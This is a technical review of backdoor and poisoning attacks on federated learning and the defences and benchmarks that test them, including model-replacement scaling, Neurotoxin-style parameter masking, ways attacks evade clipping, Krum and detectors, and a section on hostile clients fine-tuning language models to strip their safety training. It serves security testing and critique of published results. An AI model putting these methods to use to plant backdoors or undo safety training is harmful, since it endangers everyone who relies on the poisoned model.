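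Servers often apply their own learning rate, $\eta$, which changes the multiplier to $n/(\eta n_a)$. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the server selected 10 clients per round, but the multiplier was 100 because the server divided the sum of the updates by the total number of clients in the system, which was 100. A tester who multiplied by 10 would get a much weaker attack. An attacker who doesn't know the right multiplier can raise it gradually and check the next model for the backdoor.

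The attacker makes $w^*$ by training the current shared model on a mixture of backdoor and ordinary pictures, here 20 backdoor pictures in every batch of 64. The ordinary pictures keep the model's accuracy up. A learning rate lower than the honest clients' keeps $w^*$ close to the shared model, which helps the backdoor last.

A single attacker in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, both on the car pictures and in a word predictor that learned to finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Poisoning only the training data failed in the same test.

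The figures for repeated attacks on the word predictor need more caution. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that 8 hostile clients among 80,000 reached an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. With 100 clients per round, the chance that any of the eight is selected in a given round is about 1%. Even a perfect backdoor that never faded would average about 37% over the first 100 rounds, so the run was either lucky or gave the attacker more turns than random selection would. The comparison with data poisoning is also unclear, because the paper's introduction says that data poisoning would need 400 hostile clients, while the results section says 2.5%, or about 2,000.

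The same experiments showed that robust aggregation rules designed for untargeted attacks don't necessarily stop backdoors. To get past Krum, the attacker only has to submit a backdoored model close to the current one, with no multiplier, because Krum doesn't average updates. The median resists model replacement, but it lowered the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present.

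### Whether clipping is enough

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. Unlike in the earlier experiments, honest clients also had those people's 7s, correctly labelled. The attacker knew the clipping limit and trained its update to stay within it.

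About 90% of the honest updates had a size below 2. With update size limited to 3, the attacker had to keep the backdoored model within 3/30 = 0.1 of the shared one before multiplying the difference by 30. This limit stopped the attack, even with a hostile client in every round, and barely affected ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 wasn't enough alone but worked better when the server also added a little random noise to the parameters. Without any defence, the attack weakened when fewer than 1% of clients were hostile. Sun and colleagues concluded that clipping might be a valid defence against the attacks known at the time, and suggested that an attacker with several turns could find a better strategy.

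*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the test on the digits and got similar results, with a backdoor success rate of about 88% without a defence and 16% with a limit of 5 plus noise. Text was harder to protect. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still had success rates of 60% to 70% with a limit of 10, and on a sentiment task the success rate was 43% with a limit of 15. A tester therefore can't assume that a limit that works on one task will work on another.

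Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied to Sun and colleagues in *Attack of the Tails* by changing the backdoor's targets to edge-case inputs, which the model would normally handle correctly but which hardly ever occur in the data. In two of their examples, the attacker labels handwritten 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as 1s, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Honest clients have almost no such inputs, so their training doesn't correct the error.

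Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the attack:

- The attacker changes only the training data, mixing edge cases with ordinary examples. Too few edge cases made the backdoor weak, and so did using nothing else.
- The attacker also controls training and repeatedly pulls the model back to within a fixed distance of the shared one, so that clipping has nothing to cut off.
- The attacker does the same and then multiplies the update, but only as far as the limit allows.

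One hostile client took part every ten rounds. In the image and sentiment tests, the two versions of the attack in which the attacker controls training got past clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, added noise and RFA, a rule based on the geometric median. Krum makes the multiplier unnecessary, and Wang and colleagues didn't combine the two. In the image tests, the version in which the attacker controls only the data got past clipping and RFA but not Krum or Multi-Krum.

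Krum succeeded against the data-only attack, but it also excluded honest clients with similar images. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled pictures of the rare aeroplanes that the attacker was using, and Krum never selected any of the ten.

The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Clipping worked when honest clients could correct the backdoor, while edge-case attacks succeeded when honest clients couldn't. Wang and colleagues also tested intermediate cases and found that the attack was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the edge cases with correct labels, but weaker when they held 90%. A tester can judge which case applies by estimating how many real clients are likely to have the trigger in their data.

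The other key question is how often an attacker can send updates. One hostile client every ten rounds, with ten clients per round, sends 1% of all updates. If 0.01% of phones are hostile, the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest, they send 0.01% of updates. Wang and colleagues found that rarer attacks planted the backdoor more slowly but still succeeded if training went on long enough. Their experiments went no lower than one attack in 100 rounds or 0.5% hostile clients, so they don't show whether such rare attacks would succeed in a large phone network.

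They also prove that checking a neural network for backdoors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The proof doesn't rule out detectors that find most of the backdoors people actually plant.

### Splitting a trigger among clients

In a distributed backdoor attack, each hostile client trains on only part of the trigger. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) divided a pattern of coloured bars into four pieces and gave one to each of four clients. None of the clients trained on the whole pattern, but the finished model responded to it more strongly than to any single piece.

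The main experiments with a split trigger, in which each hostile client plants one part of it, gave the attackers a great deal of access. In one, all the hostile clients took part in every round, with enough honest clients to bring the total to ten. In the other, on handwritten digits, the hostile clients took one turn each, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. For comparison, a single attacker planted the whole trigger in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the split trigger still had a success rate of 89%, compared with 21% for the whole one.

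Xie, Huang and colleagues matched the number of altered pixels between the split attack and the single-attacker attack, but not the number of attackers. Each hostile update was multiplied by 100 and had a weight of 1/100 in the average, so one update was enough to replace the model. The split attack therefore had four chances to replace the model, while the single attacker had one.

Lian and colleagues separated the two effects by adding the missing comparison, in which several attackers all use the whole trigger. Across 875 training runs, going from one attacker to several raised the success rate in every case, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points. In a set-up modelled on the original, a single attacker who took four turns came within 6.1 points of the success rate of four attackers. Most of DBA's reported advantage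 therefore seems to come from the extra hostile updates. Recent papers still repeat the original explanation. *FedSurrogate* (2026), for example, credits the split with preserving the backdoor even when only some attackers take part in a round.

Splitting the trigger did help when the pieces were far apart. With one piece in each corner of the picture, the split trigger outperformed the whole one on three datasets. It was also harder to remove with Neural Cleanse, which searches the finished model for a small pattern that makes it assign any picture to one particular class, then trains the model to ignore that pattern. After this repair, the split trigger's success rate was 23 points higher than the whole trigger's.

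The pieces of a split trigger often work alone, and this is the finding that matters most for a test report. In models trained on split triggers, the best single piece typically reached 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. Someone who tests only the complete pattern could declare a defence successful while a quarter of the pattern still activates the backdoor. These results cover patches on pictures, and Lian and colleagues don't extend them to text or other data.

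### Parameters that honest clients leave alone

Bagdasaryan and colleagues noticed that backdoors in the word predictor lasted longer when they used rare phrases, because honest clients seldom change the parameters that belong to rare words. Neurotoxin, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, looks for similarly quiet parameters in any model:

1. The attacker takes the change in the shared model from the previous round as a forecast of what honest clients will do next.
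2. It marks the parameters with the largest changes, for example the top 5%.
3. It trains on the backdoor as usual, but sets the gradient to zero for every marked parameter.

Suppose the last round changed five parameters by 0.90, −0.05, 0.02, −0.70 and 0.01, and the backdoor gradient is (0.4, 0.3, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1). If the attacker zeroes the gradient for the 40% of parameters that changed most, it becomes (0, 0.3, −0.2, 0, 0.1). The backdoor then doesn't depend on changes to the first and fourth parameters, which honest clients would soon have overwritten.

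A tester could easily implement this attack incorrectly because the paper's text and pseudocode disagree. Zhang and colleagues write in the text that the attacker changes only the "bottom-k%" of parameters, and *FedSurrogate* repeats this. In Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode, however, the attacker avoids the top k% and may change the rest. With k at 5, the attacker can change 5% of the parameters in the first version and 95% in the second. In the experiments, the attack works best when the attacker masks a small share of the gradient, which fits the second version.

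The Neurotoxin experiments used norm clipping, and exactly one of the ten clients in each attacked round was hostile. The attacker took part in at least 40 rounds because the ordinary attack needed that many to reach 100% accuracy on all triggers. On a Reddit word predictor, the ordinary backdoor's accuracy fell below 50% after 11 rounds without the attacker, while Neurotoxin's stayed above 50% for 67 rounds.

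The 40 hostile updates were only about 0.2% of the 22,000 in the longest run, but each had a tenth of the weight in its round. In the phone example, with 10 million clients, 1,000 of them hostile, and 1,000 selected per round, the attacker would also send 40 updates in about 400 rounds, but each would have a thousandth of the weight.

### Triggers fitted to the current model

The attacks described so far use a trigger that the attacker picks in advance. A3FL and IBA, two attacks from 2023, instead compute a trigger that suits the shared model.

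A3FL prepares for the honest clients' training. The attacker takes a copy of the current model and trains it to ignore the trigger, then adjusts the trigger until it works on both the current model and the resistant copy. If $\delta$ is the trigger, $w'$ the resistant copy, $y^*$ the target label and $L$ the error, the attacker looks for the $\delta$ that minimises

$$L(w_t,\, x+\delta,\, y^*) + \lambda\, L(w',\, x+\delta,\, y^*)$$

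where $\lambda$ sets how much the resistant copy counts. Chen and colleagues describe A3FL as adjusting to the server's defences, but what it adapts to is the model and the ways honest training might change it.

IBA trains a small neural network that produces a different, barely visible pattern for each image. The attack then plants the backdoor gradually, keeps the poisoned model close to the shared one, and concentrates its changes on parameters that ordinary training rarely updates, much as Neurotoxin does.

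Both results assume that the attacker has a recent copy of the model and takes part in training repeatedly. These assumptions fit a hostile hospital, which receives the model every round. A phone that the server selects only once would have to fit its trigger to one version of the model, and the trigger might not work on the finished one. The phone also could not plant a backdoor gradually, as IBA does.

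Computed triggers also complicate the scoring, because a pattern optimised against a model can fool that model without any poisoning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that such test-time attacks can do everything a pixel trigger does. The tester should therefore also try the finished trigger on the model from the honest run. If it succeeds on 60% of pictures there and on 95% after the attack, the backdoor accounts for only 35 of those 95 percentage points.

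### Finding hostile updates and removing backdoors

FLAME, a defence from 2022, combines three steps. First, the server measures the angles between all pairs of updates, groups similar ones, and keeps only a group that contains more than half of the clients. It then clips the remaining updates to their median size. Finally, it adds random noise in proportion to that size to weaken any remaining backdoor. Filtering first lets the server add less noise than it would need if it used noise alone, so the model loses less accuracy.

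FLAME's first step assumes that honest clients resemble one another more than they resemble the attacker. If the clients' data is very uneven, the server may throw out an honest minority. An attacker who knows about FLAME can also turn its updates towards the honest ones. According to Lian and colleagues, one of the coordinated attacks in their review rotates and scales its updates for this purpose.

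DeepSight, also from 2022, tries to distinguish malicious clients from honest clients with unusual data. Training mostly on a backdoor is a narrow task, and it leaves traces in the last layer of a client's model, where each label has its own parameters. The server compares how much each label's parameters changed, and feeds random inputs to each client's model to see how its outputs differ from the shared model's. It groups clients whose models show similar traces and removes groups in which too many models look narrowly trained. The server judges groups rather than single clients because an honest client with data from only one or two classes can also look narrowly trained.

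With FLDetector, the server predicts each client's next update from the client's previous one and the movement of the shared model:

$$\hat\Delta_{k,t} = \Delta_{k,t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $H_t$ estimates how updates change as the model's parameters change. The server removes a client if its updates repeatedly differ from the prediction by much more than other clients' updates do. This requires a history of updates from each client, which a hospital that takes part every round builds up quickly. The method is of little use in a large phone network, where a phone may take part only once and so have no history.

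In BackdoorIndicator (2024), the server plants a harmless backdoor in the model before sending it out, by training it on a few unrelated pictures with arbitrary labels. Honest training tends to erase this backdoor, but training on another backdoor with the same target label tends to preserve it, because both train the model to connect unusual inputs with that label. The server then tests the returned models on its own pictures and rejects any client whose model still assigns the planted labels to too many of them. It doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger. An edge-case backdoor is a sensible test of this defense because its inputs are much closer to ordinary data than inputs stamped with a pattern are.

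All four of these defences examine individual updates, so the server can't run them in the ordinary way under secure aggregation. The robust learning rate (RLR), a defence from 2021, needs only a count, for each parameter, of how many clients' updates would raise it and how many would lower it. If the difference is below a threshold, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the average update. With ten clients and a threshold of 4, a nine-to-one split leaves the update as it is, but a six-to-four split reverses it. The idea is that honest clients' updates agree on the parameters that matter for the main task, while the backdoor depends on parameters where only the attackers' updates agree.

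A hostile client can't gain extra influence over the vote by scaling up its update, because the vote ignores the update's size. But honest clients with uneven data also split six to four on many parameters, and each reversal then undoes some useful training. Testers can measure this loss in a run without an attacker. If the server collects the votes under secure aggregation, it needs proof that each one is +1 or −1, since a hostile client could otherwise send a vote of 50.

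Operators can also clean the finished model with a method such as Neural Cleanse. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that this method works only for pixel patterns in image models with few classes. Searching for a patch won't find a backdoor triggered by green cars or by a sentence about pasta.

### Poisoning the fine-tuning of language models

Organisations that train a language model together usually start from an existing one and fine-tune it. Sending the whole model back and forth would be slow, so clients often use LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition. For a matrix of parameters $W$, the fine-tuned version is

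$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million parameters. With a width of 8, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many, and the clients send only those.

The effect on the model depends on the product $BA$, but a server that applies FedAvg usually averages $B$ and $A$ separately. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and two clients send $B=1, A=2$ and $B=3, A=4$. Their products are 2 and 12, which average to 7, but the server averages $B$ to 2 and $A$ to 3, which gives a product of 6. Very different matrices can also have the same effect. For example, $B=1, A=6$ and $B=6, A=1$ both give 6, but a rule such as Krum, which compares what the clients send, would treat them as far apart. A tester should therefore record the products as well as the matrices, particularly when a distance-based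 defence appears to work.

Model replacement still applies, because a hostile client can scale up its changes to either matrix. Clipping limits the change to each matrix, but the two changes compound in the product. If $B$ and $A$ are both 1 and the attacker raises each by 10%, the product rises by 21%.

Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors in a federated language model, a 120-million-parameter version of GPT-2, before LoRA became common in this setting. Their triggers were the openings of sentences about nationalities or skin colours, which the model learned to complete with insults. Such a test is easy to score because the tester knows the trigger and the intended words.

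An attacker may instead want to undo a chat model's safety training for every user, without a trigger, so that the model answers harmful requests it would normally refuse, such as requests for help with crimes. The success rate is then the share of harmful requests that the model answers. The tester also has to check that the model still performs its ordinary task.

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), Ye and co-authors had hostile clients automatically generate harmful questions and answers and fine-tune on them in the normal way. This lowered the resulting model's safety rate by as much as 70%. Existing defences against hostile updates recovered at most 4 percentage points, probably because these updates differ from ordinary ones only in the content of the training text. Fine-tuning the finished model again on safe examples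 that the server generated recovered up to 69 points.

*PEFT-as-an-Attack!* (2024), by Shenghui Li, Edith Ngai and others who also worked on Blades, reached a similar result with LoRA. The clients trained less than 1% of the model's parameters and only a small minority of them were hostile, but the fine-tuned models answered about 80% of harmful requests. Robust aggregation worked poorly when the clients' data was very uneven. Safety training afterwards brought the figure below 10%, but made the model much worse at the task the clients had trained it for.

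Both experiments date from 2024, and newer models may be more or less resistant to this kind of fine-tuning, so a red team should repeat them on the model it plans to use. It should also keep the share of hostile clients realistic for the group. In a consortium of ten companies, that share is at least 10%, because one hostile company is a tenth of the group. The team should test the repair separately, because safety examples that teach the model to refuse openly harmful requests again may not remove a backdoor activated by a trigger.

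## Independent benchmarks of attacks and defences

An independent benchmark re-runs many published attacks and defences on the same data, with the same share of hostile clients, selected in the same way. The results still depend on those conditions, but nobody chose them to suit one method.

BackFed and TFLlib provide most of the evidence on backdoors, while Blades and ByzFL focus on untargeted attacks. FLPoison, which Heyi Zhang and colleagues present in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025), covers backdoors and other kinds of poisoning. They built it because researchers had typically tested each defence in isolation against a few attacks.

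### One test for every backdoor

For BackFed's main experiments, Dao and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 photographs unevenly among 100 clients, 10 of them hostile, and the server selected 10 clients at random each round. The test had four stages:

1. The clients trained a model for 2,000 rounds with plain averaging and no attack, and it reached 74% accuracy.
2. The server switched on the defence, and training continued for 300 rounds without an attack so that the model could adjust.
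3. For the next 300 rounds, every hostile client that the server selected trained on the backdoor, poisoning 20 of the 64 pictures in each batch.
4. The attack stopped, and training continued for another 300 rounds to show how long the backdoor lasted.

The hostile clients could share a trigger but didn't know the aggregation rule. On average, one of them took part in each round, so the server received about 300 hostile updates during the attack. The table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

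| Rule | Fixed trigger | DBA (split trigger) | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2 | 37.8 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| Median | 59.5 | 16.2 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 31.9 | 100.0 |
| RLR | 11.3 | 23.4 | 64.5 | 60.8 |

The median did not help against a fixed trigger. Krum did much better, but had no effect on IBA, which computes a barely visible pattern for each image. Only RLR, which reverses a parameter's change when too few clients agree on its direction, brought IBA's success rate below 100%.

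The IBA figures need a correction because Dao and colleagues saw its patterns succeed up to 60% of the time before the attacker began poisoning the model. Poisoning may therefore account for only about 40 percentage points of the 100% success rate with plain averaging. The 60.8% success rate with RLR is close to the rate without poisoning, so RLR may have removed most of the actual backdoor. Confirming this would require testing the same patterns on a model trained with RLR and no attack.

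RLR also reduced accuracy so much, even without an attack, that few operators would accept it as protection from backdoors. When Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch with each defence and no attackers, accuracy was 74.8% with plain averaging, 73.3% with norm clipping, 68.2% with Krum, 54.1% with the median and 27.9% with RLR.

Some defences appeared to help the attacker. The fixed trigger's success rate rose from 58.2% with plain averaging to 82.6% with the trimmed mean and 86.5% with FoolsGold, a rule that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. The server's learning rate could explain part of this. Dao and colleagues found that a low rate slows the attack but also makes the backdoor last longer, because later honest updates change the model more slowly too. Plain averaging shows the same pattern when compared with the robust rules. Its backdoor was weaker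 but stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack, compared with 20 for the trimmed mean. Dao and colleagues set the rate to 0.1 for every defence that uses one, but the paper doesn't list the rate behind each result, so the comparison may partly reflect differences in learning rate between rules.

The first version of the paper recommended an intermediate rate of 0.4 to 0.6, but the later version recommends a low one. A low rate makes sense if hostile clients appear only briefly, but it prolongs the effect of any backdoor that gets in. A tester should use the rate that the deployed server will use.

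### Repeated attacks and single attacks

Dao and colleagues also tested attackers that take part in only one round and enlarge their updates to replace the model. This changed which defences worked. The figures are again average percentage success rates on CIFAR-10 with a fixed trigger.

| Rule | Repeated attack | Single enlarged attack |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2 | 99.4 |
| Median | 59.5 | 49.8 |
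| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 75.8 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 0.0 |

Norm clipping and the trimmed mean stopped the enlarged updates completely or almost completely, but did little about small, repeated ones. Krum did the opposite. Dao and colleagues suggest that the enlarged updates scored well under Krum because they were close to one another, though far from the honest ones. They conclude that Krum is reliable against repeated attacks and fails against single ones, but their results on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, don't support this as a general rule. There, Krum held the single attack to a 0.6% success rate, while a repeated edge-case attack succeeded 96.5% of the time.

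These results are a reason to test a defence against both schedules, and perhaps to combine defences, for example by clipping every update before applying Krum. BackFed's published tables don't include that combination.

### What a single success rate can hide

BackFed reports three numbers for each backdoor, and they can give very different impressions. These are the results for the fixed trigger:

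| Rule | Average over the last 30 attack rounds | Highest in any round | Rounds above 50% after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 |
| Median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 |
| RLR | 11.3% | 100.0% | 97 |

The averages for FedAvg and the median are almost identical, but the backdoor lasted 263 rounds after the attack ended under FedAvg and only 6 under the median. The high peak under the median would matter to an operator who stops training soon after an attack, while one who trains for months would care more about how long the backdoor lasts.

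The backdoor worked perfectly in at least one round against RLR, even though RLR's average looks good. An inaccurate, unstable model may sometimes give the target label to almost every picture, which would produce a high success rate with or without the trigger. The tester can check this by counting how often the model gives that label to pictures without the trigger.

The measure of durability also misses backdoors that persist below its 50% threshold. One that holds steady at 46% has a lifespan of zero. This probably explains why, on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, the edge-case attack has a lifespan of 0 rounds and the fixed trigger 263, although Dao and colleagues describe edge-case backdoors as generally more persistent. On handwriting data, where both attacks passed 50%, the edge-case backdoor lasted 198 rounds and the fixed trigger 48.

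### Defences that try to identify hostile clients

Some defences reject suspicious updates before combining the rest. Dao and colleagues measured these defences' recall, the share of hostile updates rejected, and precision, the share of rejected updates that are hostile. The results below are percentages for A3FL on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
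| FLAME | 3.9 | 10.3 | 99.6 |
| DeepSight | 1.3 | 2.7 | 96.9 |
| FLDetector | 40.0 | 20.0 | 93.5 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 12.9 | 93.5 | 17.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 84.5 | 84.5 | 60.5 |

A server that rejects every update is a useful baseline for these numbers. When 10 of 100 clients are hostile and the server selects 10 at random, about 15% of the updates are hostile in rounds that include at least one hostile client, so rejecting every update would give a precision of about 15% and a recall of 100% in those rounds.

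BackdoorIndicator plants a harmless backdoor and checks whether it survives in each client's model. In rounds without hostile clients, it wrongly rejected 99.1% of updates. It held the A3FL attack to 17.2%, which contradicts the paper's statement that attacks of this kind defeat all the detectors, but it did so mostly by preventing the model from learning anything. The model's accuracy without an attack was 61.3%, the lowest among the six detectors in BackFed.

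FLAME did worse than rejecting updates at random. Judging by its precision and recall, it rejected roughly four in ten honest updates but only one in ten hostile ones. FLAME may be weak on uneven data, where an honest client's update may look more unusual than a careful attacker's. Poor tuning or a coding error could also explain the result, since Dao and colleagues warn that FLAME's method of grouping updates is sensitive to its settings and that their code may contain errors.

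They call Multi-Krum the best detector, but they gave it the exact number of hostile updates in every round, which no real server has, and it rejected exactly that many. Each hostile update it missed therefore meant one honest update rejected in its place, so its precision and recall were always equal. For the same reason, it never raised a false alarm in a round without attackers. A fairer test would use one fixed estimate of that number for the whole run.

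Even with that advantage, Multi-Krum missed 15.5% of the hostile updates, or about 46 over the whole attack, which was enough for A3FL to succeed 60.5% of the time. In the paper's text, Multi-Krum also reduces the success rate of edge-case attacks to below 20%, but the figure in the results table is 35.4%. On the handwriting data, Multi-Krum found only 26.3% of hostile updates with a fixed trigger. DeepSight found 93.7% of them, but only 10.4% on CIFAR-10.

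In BackFed's CIFAR-10 tests, FLDetector has the same precision (40%) and recall (20%) for all five attacks. These numbers would fit a detector that flagged the same five clients, two of them hostile, whatever the attack. Dao and colleagues write that FLDetector harms the model by removing too many honest clients, but without an attack, the model trained with FLDetector reaches 74.1% accuracy, the highest among the six detectors. Readers choosing a defence from BackFed's findings should check the tables as well as the numbered remarks.

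### When attackers are not selected together

In the original DBA experiments, clients holding different pieces of a trigger always took part together or within a few rounds of one another. Dao and colleagues removed this condition and kept the total number of altered pixels the same as for a fixed trigger. DBA then had a success rate of 37.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for the fixed trigger. When they restored conditions similar to the original ones, DBA became stronger and lasted longer.

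Random selection rarely brings all the pieces together in one round. If ten hostile clients divide four pieces as evenly as possible, and the server selects 10 of 100 clients each round, all four pieces will appear together about once in 630 rounds. A 300-round attack will more likely than not never have such a round.

Timing doesn't fully explain DBA's poor results. On handwriting data, the server selected 30 clients per round, so all four pieces of the trigger should have appeared together in about 7% of rounds, or around 22 times during the attack. DBA still had a success rate of only 0.2%, compared with 65.2% for the whole trigger. The whole trigger was only 4 by 4 pixels there, so each DBA client may have had too few pixels to train on. Lian and colleagues also found that DBA's reported advantage came mostly from extra hostile updates. Given both findings, the split trigger is a poor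 choice as the only multi-client attack in a test.

Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two methods of making backdoors last longer, worked better when all the hostile clients trained on the same dataset. When their data differs, the clients pick different parameters to hide the backdoor in, so the combined backdoor covers more of the model and is more likely to overlap with parameters that honest clients change. Many papers don't mention whether their attackers share data, although malware on separate phones would have to send files between them to do so.

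### Errors in published attack code

Dao and colleagues reviewed the official code for several attacks and found errors that made the attacks look better than they were. The first version of their paper names three examples.

- The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade detection, also includes a version of the DeepSight defence. It calculates the distances between groups of updates incorrectly, which makes DeepSight much worse at detecting the attack.
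- Neurotoxin's code uses the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it. A model that has simply memorised the poisoned examples will then pass, even if the backdoor doesn't work on new ones.
- A3FL's code has the error mentioned earlier, which lets marked pictures contain values from −2 to 2.

The A3FL case is less clear than the other two. Pictures are often rescaled before training by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which spreads CIFAR-10's values over roughly −2 to 2. If A3FL's code does this before adding the trigger, its limits are almost right. The attack became less effective after the correction, but that doesn't settle the question, because any tighter limit on the trigger would weaken the attack. A tester can check by converting a marked picture back to an ordinary image file and testing whether it still triggers the backdoor.

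A3FL still succeeded 96.9% of the time against plain averaging in BackFed, assuming those results come from the corrected code. An attack can therefore still work even if an error in its code invalidates a published number.

The defence in the 3DFed example shows how easily such errors go unnoticed. Attack designers have more reason to investigate when their attack fails unexpectedly than when a defence fails against it. A simple precaution is to test each defence first on an attack that the defence's designers reported stopping. If the defence fails this test, the code or the settings are probably wrong.

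### Ideal and practical conditions

Chen and colleagues used TFLlib to run six backdoor attacks under conditions they call ideal and practical, and compared the results. Each simulation had 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were hostile, and the server selected 10 clients at random per round. The six datasets contained photographs, handwriting, news articles, film reviews, shopping records and hospital discharge records. Only some of the attacks worked with text and tables.

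Data was evenly divided under ideal conditions, and every device and connection was reliable. Under practical conditions, the data was uneven, weak devices did less training, and some updates never reached the server. FEMNIST kept its natural division by writer in both cases.

If $a_t$ is an attack's success rate in round $t$ and the last tenth of the run contains $R$ rounds, TFLlib's measures of average success and fluctuation are

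$$\mu = \frac{1}{R}\sum_t a_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_t (a_t-\mu)^2}$$

An attack that succeeds 70% of the time in every round and one that alternates between 100% and 40% both have a $\mu$ of 70, but $\sigma$ is 0 for the first and 30 for the second. A paper that reported only the final round could give the second attack's success rate as 100%. Chen and colleagues call $\sigma$ a variance, though it is a standard deviation. Their printed formula also includes one round too many, so a perfect attack would score 102% in a run of 500 rounds. Anyone reimplementing the measure should correct the formula.

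Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets under ideal conditions. The practical results varied much more:

- On hospital records, the edge-case attack remained effective, but DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin were much weaker.
- On shopping records, DBA reached a high success rate at one hostile share, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point.
- On photographs, news articles and film reviews, several attacks still had high success rates.

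The collapse on shopping records matters because an operator could notice it without knowing the trigger. The edge-case attack on hospital records is more worrying because it worked consistently with a comparatively small loss of accuracy.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between ideal and practical conditions partly to random selection and small numbers of attackers. Their experiment can't show this because, according to the paper's description of the settings, both conditions used the same random selection and the same proportions of attackers. Only the data, devices and connections differed. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that moderate differences between clients can make some backdoors weaker or less stable.

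Those differences were moderate, and real hospitals could differ far more. With 100 clients and the α of 0.9 they used, two examples with the same label have a 2.1% chance of belonging to the same client, compared with 1% for an even split and 2.9% at BackFed's α of 0.5.

Some of the instability may also be due to chance. In a run of 500 rounds with one hostile client, the server selects that client in about five of the last 50 rounds. In about 11% of runs, it selects the client in two or fewer of them, and the measured success rate could be quite different. Chen and colleagues interpret irregular results, in which more attackers sometimes do worse, as a sign that the attacks are fragile. One would also expect irregular results from too few repeated runs, and the paper doesn't report any repeats.

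The study is an unfinished preprint from March 2026, with an editing note still in the text. It tests no defences beyond plain averaging, so it can't show which ones are worth using. TFLlib includes untargeted attacks, but the paper leaves out their results because they were incomplete. It also omits many attack settings, including how much each attack enlarges its updates. This is a particular problem for model replacement, which depends on enlarging updates. Chen and colleagues say they assume attackers don't do this. If they applied that assumption to model replacement too, its poor results on tabular data are unsurprising.

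### Are poisoning risks overstated?

Before either of these benchmarks existed, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that simple defences that need little computation made federated learning highly robust. They tested three datasets, with proportions of hostile clients that they considered realistic for production systems. Their conclusion concerns untargeted attacks, which have to outweigh honest clients across the whole model. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour on only a few inputs, so it may succeed with much less influence.

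*On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (2023), by Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, criticised how researchers test defences. According to Chen and colleagues, Khan's team found that about 40% of earlier studies used FedSGD, in which each client contributes a single training step per round, although most real systems use FedAvg. FedAvg was less vulnerable in their analysis because it needs fewer rounds, which gives an attacker fewer opportunities. They also found that FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model from stored updates, did well on simple pictures of digits and clothes but poorly on CIFAR-10. Tests on simple datasets can therefore make defences, as well as attacks, look more effective than they are.

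In Blades, Li and colleagues saw much more damage when clients took 20 local steps instead of one, which counts against the argument about FedAvg. An attacker gets fewer rounds with FedAvg but can do more in each. Which effect is larger depends on the attack, so a tester should use the number of local steps planned for the real system.

The strongest reason to think that benchmarks exaggerate the risk to phones is the number of hostile clients they assume. BackFed makes 10% of clients hostile even in its test on tweets, which has 660,120 clients, so the attacker controls about 66,000 users. At the 0.01% limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose, the attacker would control about 66.

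But 66 attackers might be enough if the server has no defence. With 50 clients per round, the server would select one of the 66 about once every 200 rounds, so the chance of selecting at least one during BackFed's 200-round attack is 63%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had shown that a single enlarged update can plant a backdoor under plain averaging. In BackFed's tests on tweets and Reddit comments, model replacement had a success rate above 95%, which persisted for 200 rounds after the attack. Those tests involved many more attackers, so they don't show how long one update's effect would last. Even so, they give operators a reason not to rely on attackers being rare when a simple limit on update size would block the enlarged update.

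Chen and colleagues argue that practical attackers should never enlarge updates because doing so visibly lowers accuracy. In BackFed's test on tweets, accuracy fell by more than 3% when the attack began but gradually recovered while the backdoor remained. An operator would have to notice the initial drop and respond to it, which seems too uncertain to justify excluding such attacks from a test.

For a small group of organisations, a 10% share of attackers is realistic, since one hostile hospital among ten is enough to reach it. BackFed may slightly understate what that hospital could do, because its simulated attackers take part only when they are randomly selected.

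Both benchmarks also understate the attacker's skill. BackFed's hostile clients don't know which defence they face, and TFLlib tests its attacks without any defence. The PoiSAFL experiments showed how much more damage an attacker can do by knowing the type of defence. Dao and colleagues point out that most backdoor attacks need so much extra training time that a server could exclude them by setting a deadline, but an attacker who knew the deadline could try to prepare the trigger in advance or use an attack that needs less training time.

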